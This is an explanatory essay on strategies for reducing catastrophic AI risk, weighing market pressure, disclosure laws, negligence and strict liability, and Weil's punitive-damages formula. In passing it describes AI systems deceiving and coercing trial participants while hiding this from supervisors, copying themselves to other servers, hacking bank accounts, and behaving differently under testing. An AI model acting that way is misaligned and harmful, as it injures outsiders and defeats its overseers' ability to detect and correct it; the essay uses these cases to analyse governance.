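# Strategies for reducing AI risk compared: markets, liability, insurance, state law, agreements, deterrence and defence in depth

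## What is a theory of change for reducing AI risk?

A theory of change is an account of how an action leads, step by step, to a wanted result, and of the assumptions behind each step. The evaluation researcher Carol Weiss popularised the term in the 1990s, arguing that complex social programmes are hard to judge because their designers seldom spell out why they expect them to work. Governments now use the idea widely. In the UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the official guidance on evaluating policy, a theory of change runs from resources and activities to long-term impact and records how strong the evidence is for each assumption. The guidance also suggests working out a "negative programme theory", which covers all the reasons why the steps might not happen. The Government of Canada's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation* explains that an evaluator needs the mechanisms and risks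 as well as the sequence of expected results, so as to check each link against what happened.

People worried about catastrophic risk from AI (mass death or very large damage) have proposed lawsuits, compulsory insurance, state laws, licensed inspectors, pacts to slow AI development and threats of sabotage. Most of the proposals target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Each proposal contains a theory of change, though its supporters do not always write it down.

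### A disclosure law, step by step

Suppose a law makes developers publish how they guard against severe risks, and this reveals that one company's safeguards are weak. The company then improves because customers leave, injured people sue, or a regulator steps in. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives part of this reasoning. It argues that without knowing what companies do, the public cannot propose concrete improvements, and a government cannot easily tell whether it needs further rules.

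Existing laws contain the beginning of this chain. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. They must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within thirty days. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice agree to send each framework update to the EU's AI Office.

The first step assumes that developers describe what they really do, and then keep doing it. The next assumes that a reader can spot the weak point, and there is some evidence on this. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. In 64 percent of material changes, a reader could not learn from the developer's own account of the revision that the commitment had changed in that direction.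 The figure drops to 30 percent if it is enough for the account to mention the type of commitment. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers left weakenings unmentioned more often than strengthenings (70 percent against 52). An AI model did the first pass of the coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The old and new texts are mostly public, and a regulator with staff can compare them line by line. A customer is unlikely to do this, so the finding is a bigger problem for the chain that relies on customers than for the one that relies on regulators.

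Then someone with power over the company has to care and be able to act. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that developers enforce their current policies themselves, so no outside check holds them to their promises. The theory also assumes that any improvement customers or courts force will lower the risk, and not just produce a better document.

### Theories of victory

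A theory of change can be sound at every step and still leave the world far from safe. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, therefore argued in 2024 that people working on AI governance should also state a theory of victory, meaning an endgame and a strategy for reaching it. In the endgame, existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction or permanent ruin) stays negligible indefinitely, or at least long enough for humanity to plan its future carefully. The endgame must also leave later choices open, which excludes a safe but permanent dictatorship. The strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every lab to stop voluntarily and at once, and it must consist of actions someone can take, so hoping for a lucky technical barrier is not enough.

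A strategy has to keep the yearly risk of catastrophe very low because small risks compound. With a constant 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Convergence Analysis asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, which for a constant risk means well under 1 percent a year. Nuclear deterrence is not a victory by this standard, because it depends on nuclear powers behaving rationally for as long as the weapons exist.

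Convergence Analysis discusses three candidates without choosing between them:

- A moratorium, in which countries jointly forbid AI development beyond some threshold. It gives security for as long as it holds, and humanity could lift it later. But it needs unprecedented coordination and tight control over computing power, while each state has reason to fear that a rival will defect.
- An "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that enforces such a ban. This eases the enforcement problem by assuming that somebody has already solved the control problem. A mistake in building it could be permanent.
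- Defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Governments and companies would push defensive technologies, such as better cybersecurity, so that they stay ahead of offensive ones. Profit does not reliably steer companies that way, and sometimes nobody can say in advance which side a technology will help.

Barnett and Scher (2025) question defensive acceleration in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* because biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against.

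The usual theories of change for lawsuits, insurance and state laws have no stated endgame. These measures may still help by gaining time or keeping several endgames possible. Supporters of a moratorium state an endgame but have yet to explain how governments would come to sign one.

### Four dangers

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an eventual worldwide halt to advanced AI development, sort the dangers into four kinds. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests and people can no longer stop them. The second is misuse, in which malicious or careless people use AI to cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon. The third is a war between great powers, which AI could bring on. The fourth is a lasting concentration of power, such as a global dictatorship that nobody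 can undo.

People disagree about how likely each of these is. Barnett and Scher treat loss of control as the default outcome if superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) arrives soon. Others put the odds much lower. In a piece on scenario planning, Convergence Analysis describes a forecasting tournament in which subject experts gave much higher estimates of AI extinction risk than skilled generalist forecasters, and months of debate did not bring the two groups together. The evidence is most direct for misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The case for worrying about war and lasting concentration of power rests mostly on reasoning about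 incentives.

A measure that reduces one danger can increase another. If the US government took over frontier AI development and raced for dominance, it could keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but Barnett and Scher expect such a project to carry high risks of war, loss of control and lock-in.

### Three economic problems

Companies may not deal with these dangers unprompted because much of the harm would be an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. A developer and its customers share the gains from a new model, but a catastrophe would harm everyone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a narrower version, in which a disaster at any one lab destroys the value of all the labs. Each lab counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds. With three equal labs, each ignores two-thirds of the industry's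 expected loss when it decides how fast to go. Gan leaves out losses to the rest of society, so the full externality is larger than the one in the model.

A related problem is that private buyers pay for too little of public goods, which are things people can use without paying and without using them up. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) places exploratory safety research close to this category, because a lab pays for it up front and its rivals benefit from the findings. The paper infers from this that too little of this research is done, but does not measure the shortfall. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it does not collect the full benefit of a safer model, but the competing firms generally invest more than would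 maximise the industry's profit. Underinvestment is therefore a particular worry among frontier developers, which supply the models.

When companies race and one cuts safety testing to release sooner, its competitors feel pressure to do the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how all of them can end up investing less in safety than they would like, while their relative positions barely change. The problem is worse between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but not easily beyond a country's borders.

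In Gan's illustrative model, three competing labs take 18 months to get through the "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch that to 69 months. The 18-month figure is an input from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and the model calculates the 69 months. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan also asks how much of the difference in catastrophe risk comes from the contest for first place and how much from the externality. The answer depends on which of the two a policy removes first. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of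 catastrophe, and 69 percent if the chance is 25 percent. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 and 44 percent of the gap, respectively. In this model, a policy that ended only the contest could remove most of the extra risk.

Races are not inevitable, though. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that risk a shared disaster whenever the more capable of them moves ahead of a safety threshold. Call the fastest possible speed of development 1, let the threshold rise at speed g, and let both firms' profits grow at rate α − β when they race side by side. Starting level with each other and with the threshold, the two firms do at least as well by keeping to it as by racing forever if

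λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is the effective rate of disaster in a race. If racing would raise profits by 10 percent a year and safety advances at half the top speed, the cut-off is a disaster rate of 5 percent a year. Mutual benefit does not settle the matter, because each firm would also gain by pulling ahead alone. When the risk is low, both firms race. In a middle range they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Only when the risk is high does restraint alone survive.

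*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that a higher risk of catastrophe does not stop the race. Whether risk restrains firms depends largely on whether a firm can reduce its own risk by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can, because the danger depends on the leader, and the leader can pause. If a rival would reach the same dangerous point anyway, a firm that holds back loses its market without protecting anyone.

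### Before harm and after it

Some rules apply before any harm occurs and require a developer to obtain a licence, run a test, admit an inspector or publish a framework. Remedies that apply after harm, chiefly damages in court, make someone pay for the injury. Insurance works at both stages, because the insurer pays out after harm but can set conditions beforehand.

An after-harm remedy can also prevent harm. A company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid it, and it can use knowledge that no regulator has to pick the cheapest effective precaution. This works badly if the damages would exceed everything the company owns, if victims cannot prove what caused their loss, or if the catastrophe is so large that there might be no court left to sue in.

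Before-harm rules avoid those difficulties, but the people who write them must know in advance which precautions work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that do not help, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds a partial solution in medical device regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer specify in advance which changes to a device are acceptable, so the agency need not review every modification. A similar rule for frontier AI would set capability thresholds and test methods beforehand, and the regulator would become involved when a change fell outside those limits.

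### Five questions for any strategy

The literature review *Advanced AI governance* sorts its field by key actors, the levers each actor holds, and how others can influence those actors. If we add knowledge, scope and speed, we get five questions for identifying the assumptions in any strategy.

1. Who must act? It may be judges, insurers, a state legislature, a handful of chief executives, or the governments of the United States and China.
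2. What makes them act? Profit, legal duty, fear of damages and fear of the catastrophe itself are different motives, and they fail under different conditions.
3. What must they know? Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so that a dangerous ability can escape notice before release. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities from each other.
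4. Which dangers does it reach? A rule on product safety may reduce misuse and do nothing about war.
5. Does it work in time?

The last question depends on how fast AI is advancing. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. As of December, the strongest agents often finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, and the leading companies use AI for most of their code and a growing share of their research. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of other leading American AI companies voiced support. On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino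 reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), but Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation for companies to press ahead and police themselves. Nobody knows whether Gan's 18-month takeoff period is realistic, or when it would begin. If it is realistic, and if three-quarters of the danger falls in its last three months, as Gan assumes, a lawsuit filed at the start could easily still be in court at the end.

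## Will market forces make AI safe without new law?

Unsafe products are usually bad for business. A bank will not let a chatbot handle customers' money if the chatbot invents account rules, so a developer that fixes this fault can sell to the bank. A scandal drives customers away, and investors avoid companies that look likely to have one. Developers also tend to learn of a fault before regulators do, and can often fix it before a legislature has finished debating it. Some people therefore think governments can leave AI safety to competition and existing law.

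### How markets could reward safety

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes four channels for market pressure: insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence. In procurement, a large buyer sets conditions that suppliers must meet to win a contract. The US military does this with an annual budget of $916 billion, and Walmart and Apple do it for labour conditions and product quality in their supply chains. A hospital group could likewise refuse any AI model that comes without independent test results.

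Due diligence is the checking that investors do before they put money in. The paper expresses an investor's reasoning as a formula:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the possible returns, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. To an investor with a λ of 0.5, an AI project with an expected return of $10 billion and a standard deviation of $8 billion is worth $6 billion. If better testing halves the standard deviation, the value rises by $2 billion to $8 billion, which gives the company a reason to test. But E(X) covers only the investor's own returns, so harm to other people counts only if someone makes the company pay for it, as Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge.

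All four channels need information, so the paper proposes that developers publish comparable figures, such as how much computing power they use each quarter for safety work and for training, and what they found when they tried to make their models misbehave. It cites funds that invest by environmental and social criteria as a warning, because inconsistent measures let companies look greener than they were. A standard format would help with that problem, but it would not by itself make a company with bad figures publish them.

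Two of the paper's cases show how market pressure might work. When use of Zoom's video-calling service surged during the COVID-19 pandemic, weak encryption threatened the company's reputation. Zoom hired outside security firms to examine its systems and introduced end-to-end encryption. The people at risk were Zoom's own users, who could switch to another service. After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the company paid $65 billion in clean-up and legal costs, and its market value fell by $105 billion, or 55 percent. Investors then demanded fuller disclosure of its risks. BP's case is weaker evidence that markets can work without help from the law, because courts and regulators imposed much of the cost that frightened investors, who pressed for change only after the spill.

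*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds it uncertain how much insurers, investors and business customers will demand audits of frontier developers, and treats a legal requirement as a hedge in case that demand is too weak.

The argument that markets can move faster than regulators is stronger. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield, a law professor, and Freedman, who heads a group that promotes licensed private inspectors, accept that AI changes in weeks or months while regulators need years, and that companies hold technical knowledge governments lack. They also point to private rule-making that worked, such as American railways' agreement on time zones, track gauges and signals. But each railway had a reason to comply, because it gained when its trains could run on a neighbour's track, whereas an AI developer may gain by skipping a test that its rivals pay for. Hadfield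 and Freedman conclude that only government can set a minimum standard that binds everyone, which also protects careful developers from being undercut.

### Customers and outsiders

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, distinguishes product accidents, which harm the customer, from non-product accidents, which harm a third party. Trout also separates small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million, and gives AI examples of each combination.

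| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows bad advice from a model and suffers a minor loss | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted work |
| Large and rare | A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a client's widely used platform | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone stops it |

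Markets can do a lot to reduce harm to customers. People pay less for a product they expect to hurt them, so a company that makes its product safer can charge more or sell more. In the simplest economic models, this gives companies enough reason to take care even without lawsuits. The incentive is weaker when buyers cannot tell how safe a product is. A company's good reputation can partly make up for this, but Trout reports that reputation works less well as the number of competitors grows or their products become more alike. Competition can also lead companies with near-identical products to spend too much on safety to win each other's customers.

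Outsiders have no purchase to withdraw. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $50 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion harm to outsiders by 0.1 percentage points. Its value to society is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

which is twice what it costs. If the company itself would lose only $10 billion in the disaster, through lost sales, damages and a lower share price, the precaution is worth

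0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

to the company, and it declines. Nobody in the company has to be reckless or misinformed for this to happen. The company would break even only if it stood to lose $50 billion, half of the total harm.

Now suppose that customers would bear the whole $100 billion loss and that they know the odds. Together they would pay up to $100 million more for the safer version, so the company takes the precaution and makes a profit. If they think the precaution reduces the risk half as much as it does, they will pay at most $50 million more, and the company no longer profits from taking it.

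An accident at one company can also damage its competitors. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, US nuclear operators realised that they were "hostages of each other", because the public judged the whole industry by its worst plant. If the disaster in the example would also cost two rival developers $10 billion each, the precaution is worth $30 million to the three companies together. That is still less than the precaution costs, and the company that has to pay for it counts only its own $10 million benefit.

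If this reasoning is right, developers will work hard on the faults that annoy customers and neglect rare disasters, and Trout thinks they do. Companies have a commercial reason to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), because unreliable models sell badly for important work. By contrast, OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to study the control of future superhuman systems, and journalists have reported that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Trout also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples of such research included work on biased decisions. This weakly suggests that experts worry most about the neglect of extreme risks, but the survey measured opinions, not company spending.

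### Robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, probably has the best safety record of any AI product whose failures can kill people. Its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to company data in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, with 93 percent fewer involving pedestrians and 86 percent fewer involving cyclists.

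Waymo calculates the human benchmark itself from police reports and local mileage. It raises the human figure for injury crashes by 32 percent because people do not report every minor collision, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, covers some 50 million earlier miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers, almost the same reduction as Waymo reports, although in Austin the robotaxis crashed slightly more often than people did. Critics object that the comparison favours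 Waymo because its cars are new and have automatic braking, while the average human driver is sometimes distracted and in an old car.

Pedestrians and cyclists are outsiders, so their gains count against a simple version of Trout's argument. A company can protect people who pay it nothing if the same precaution also protects its passengers. It has another reason to protect them when everyone can see the harm and knows whose car caused it.

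Markets alone did not produce this record. Since 2021 a federal order has required Waymo to report crashes, defined as any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. The company also needs permission to operate. In May 2026 it paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites, as *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports. Federal data showed no Waymo incident connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, so there at least the company acted before anyone was hurt. But in November California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars entered a construction closure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and then paused its freeway rides nationwide.

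Clubic notes that even 271 million miles are too few for Waymo to compare fatal crashes separately. Minor collisions happen often enough for a company and its critics to learn from them. An AI developer has no comparable data for estimating the chance that its model will help cause a mass-casualty attack.

### Models that guess

Markets should be even better at discouraging guessing, because the customer who relies on a wrong answer bears the loss. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis asks leading models factual questions. For the questions each model fails to answer correctly, it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, reported 50 percent for Anthropic's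 Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

A private firm publishes these figures, so buyers did not need a new law to get them. Google's low rates show that a leading developer can reduce guessing. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 guessed at least half the time, so customers have not forced every leading company to do the same.

Customers may have sensible reasons for this. A model that answers 80 percent of questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the rest is wrong about 12 percent of the time. One that answers 40 percent correctly and guesses on 11 percent of the rest is wrong about 7 percent of the time, but it leaves more than half the questions unanswered. A programmer who can check each answer might prefer the first model, and a pharmacist the second. The tests do not show whether anyone switched supplier because of the results,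 so they are stronger evidence that buyers can compare models than that buyers penalize the suppliers of worse ones.

### Cheap Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the clearest case of buyers putting price ahead of a security warning. In November the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of them. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 adopting these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the investigators that they choose models for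 performance, cost, response speed and flexibility.

The chairmen compare this with the case of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms suppliers. In 2012 another House committee warned that their equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The carriers kept the savings and taxpayers bore much of the cost, as in the $50 million example. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), expects companies to ignore security whenever that lowers the initial cost.

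That is too sweeping. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all model output as untrusted, checks the model files for tampering and uses several overlapping safeguards. Uren finds the investigation vague about which risks are specific to Chinese models. If the extra danger to DoorDash is small, buying the cheaper model and guarding against its faults is a reasonable choice. The chairmen also want to promote American technology, and their case studies cover only three companies.

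A buyer's precautions do less to protect third parties. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The committee also cites reports that the attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in September and October used a hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. DoorDash can run its own copy of such a model carefully, but it cannot stop a stranger from misusing another copy. Many customers choose open-weight models because they can modify them, so demand may favour the feature that makes misuse easier.

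The investigation also turned up a problem with disclosure. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anysphere released a coding model called Composer 2 in March and only later disclosed that it had built it on Kimi, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. At first, customers who wanted to avoid Chinese models could not have known that Composer 2 was based on one. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that Cursor has since told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor said this during a congressional inquiry, and its new owner, SpaceX, develops competing models, so it is hard to credit the change to customers.

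### What the case for markets assumes

Relying on markets assumes that buyers can see the risk. This assumption holds fairly well for guessing, which outsiders can test, and for robotaxi crashes, which the law requires Waymo to report. It held poorly for Composer 2 and holds poorly for safety frameworks, where developers often don't mention that they have weakened a commitment. It may fail altogether for the most dangerous abilities, because a developer's own tests can miss them.

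It also assumes that the people harmed are buyers, or that protecting buyers protects everyone else. The second assumption can hold, as Waymo shows, but it fails for a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a bank, where a model can do exactly what its user wants and still help cause the disaster. Most of the catastrophic risk discussed in AI policy is of this kind, which makes this the most serious failure among the assumptions.

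Finally, small failures have to come before large ones, so that companies can learn from them. Hallucinations fit this pattern, since a chatbot that invents a refund policy loses its owner a little money and causes some embarrassment. The nuclear industry learned from Three Mile Island, after which US operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Trout calls this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but notes that it relied on federal regulators who could revoke an operator's licence. Frontier AI may produce similar warnings, and the South Korean breaches could be one. But nothing ensures that a model able to help design a pandemic virus will first be involved in a minor outbreak, or that developers would have time to respond before releasing a more capable model.

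## Can lawsuits make developers pay for the risks they create?

A developer that would lose only $10 billion in a $100 billion disaster has too little reason to prevent it. Tort law could give developers more reason to prevent harm by letting people sue whoever injured them, even without a purchase or contract. A cyclist can sue a careless driver, for example, and a bank can sue a developer whose model broke into its systems. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has as much reason to prevent a stranger's loss as its own.

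The threat of a lawsuit can reduce risk before anyone sues, because a developer that foresees a large award can test for longer, add safeguards or postpone a release. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro Law, compares liability with a carbon tax. A tax suits carbon dioxide because each tonne does the same damage and nobody can trace a flood to one driver's exhaust. Liability is a better fit for AI, since victims will often know which model hurt them, but nobody can measure a model's risk well enough to tax it.

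### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. This duty already covers frontier developers in the United States, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). In one of their examples, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. In another, a user tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts.

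To win, the injured person must prove that the developer took too little care, that this caused the injury, and that someone could have foreseen an injury of that kind. Courts treat a failure to follow industry practice as strong evidence of carelessness. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes that voluntary AI safety standards therefore already carry legal force. A developer that skips a test its rivals run takes a legal risk even if no regulator requires the test.

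Liability for criminal misuse is harder to predict. Some courts will hold a company responsible for failing to guard against foreseeable misuse of its product, while others have protected gun manufacturers from such claims. Developers will struggle to call misuse unforeseeable after publishing warnings about it. For example, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

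Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. Weil wants them to add the training and deployment of AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and goals. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and carry a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues that frontier training is clearly uncommon because it needs so much computing power. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, replies that this claim will be harder to maintain as more companies build equally dangerous models. Product liability, which mixes strict liability and negligence, may also apply, but American courts have not settled whether software is a product.

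Suppose a developer follows every known safety practice and its model still steals money from strangers' bank accounts. Strict liability would make the developer pay, but under negligence it might not have to, because the victims would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the theft. Weil expects that victims will often be unable to do this, since nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. Strict liability is also the only one of the two rules that rewards developers for discovering new precautions.

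Ramakrishnan thinks that Weil underrates negligence. A court can find that releasing a model at all was careless if the remaining risk was too high, just as Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. In the cases Ramakrishnan found, AI developers all answered complaints about a model's dangerous behaviour by claiming to have taken reasonable precautions. None argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour. Ramakrishnan would also let a plaintiff reach the jury by showing only that a model had clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user's suicide.

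Strict liability has its own drawback, because it makes developers pay for harm to outsiders without rewarding them for benefits to outsiders. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers, but it may help defenders more. Weil would subsidize such benefits and still make developers pay for the harm. This is sound in principle, but it requires a government to identify the beneficial models and subsidize them.

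The suits so far support Ramakrishnan's view, because jurors need little technical knowledge to see that a chatbot should not encourage suicide. They are a poor test of Weil's harder case, a new kind of failure that no established precaution would have stopped.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Neither rule deals fully with a catastrophe. Take the precaution from the last section, which costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose that the law now holds the company responsible for the whole $100 billion, but that the company owns only $30 billion in assets. It cannot lose more than it has, so to the company the precaution is worth at most

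0.001 × $30 billion = $30 million

This is three times what the precaution was worth to the company when it expected to lose $10 billion, but still $20 million less than the precaution costs. The company declines to take it, even though it is worth $100 million to society. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because it could not pay the damages a court might order. As Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out, a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets.

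Negligence can work better than strict liability here, because a careful company escapes the damages altogether. Ramakrishnan makes the point with trillion-dollar harms, but it also applies to the $50 million precaution. Suppose the precaution reduces the chance of disaster from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and a jury would consider any company that took it careful. Under strict liability, the company saves the same $30 million as before. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees it from an expected loss of

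0.003 × $30 billion = $90 million

so it spends the $50 million. This depends on the jury recognising the right precaution. If the jury would call the company careful either way, negligence gives it no reason to act.

Liability can also make a company more reckless when it is close to bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused an enormous accident and is waiting for the verdict. Racing to build a more powerful system might earn enough to save the company, and if that goes wrong too, its owners would lose little more.

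### Weil's proposal

Weil proposes making developers pay for part of the risk of catastrophe before one happens. Besides strict liability, the proposal uses punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victim's loss. A jury would add them when an AI system caused modest harm that could easily have been much worse.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

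The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensation.
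- CT is the total expected harm that the system does on a scale courts can compensate.
- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

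Consider a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, leaving out future generations. One-millionth of that gives N = $80 billion. Let CT be $200 million and CP be $2 million. If the plaintiff's injury is as closely related to the extinction risk as the average injury, EP/EA is 1 and

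S = $80 billion × ($2 million / $200 million) × 1 = $800 million

If the relation is only a quarter as strong, as when EP is 0.2 and EA is 0.8, the award drops to $200 million. The developer therefore gains most by preventing accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe. Harm caused by an AI system that deceives its supervisors would lead to a much larger award than harm caused by one that misreads a timetable.

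The scheme would give the company in the $50 million example a reason to take the precaution if a smaller, related accident were certain to happen. The precaution cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, so N falls from $300 million to $200 million. The company saves $100 million in punitive damages by spending $50 million, and it can afford the awards. But a company with $30 billion in assets could not pay the $80 billion in the extinction example. Weil's proposal can therefore make developers pay for the risk of catastrophes larger than their assets only if the expected harm is less than those assets.

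CT also needs a more precise definition. Weil first defines it as expected harm, then suggests that juries could use the harm the system actually did. These differ when the smaller accident may never happen. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of doing $200 million of harm. If juries use the actual harm, punitive awards total $80 billion in one case out of ten, so the developer expects to pay only $8 billion. Using the expected harm of $20 million raises the expected payment to $80 billion, but it also multiplies every award by ten, so the plaintiff with a $2 million injury would be due $8 billion.

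### Constitutional limits

American courts would not allow these awards today. State law generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, which is harder to prove than negligence. The US Supreme Court also limits their size under the Constitution's due process guarantee. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected a punitive award of 145 times the compensation and said that few awards above nine times would be lawful. The $800 million award is 400 times the plaintiff's compensation, the $200 million award is 100 times, and the awards in Weil's clinical trial are 200 times. Under a nine-to-one limit, the plaintiff with a $2 million injury could receive at most $18 million in punitive damages. All the plaintiffs together could receive at most $1.8 billion, about 2 percent of N.

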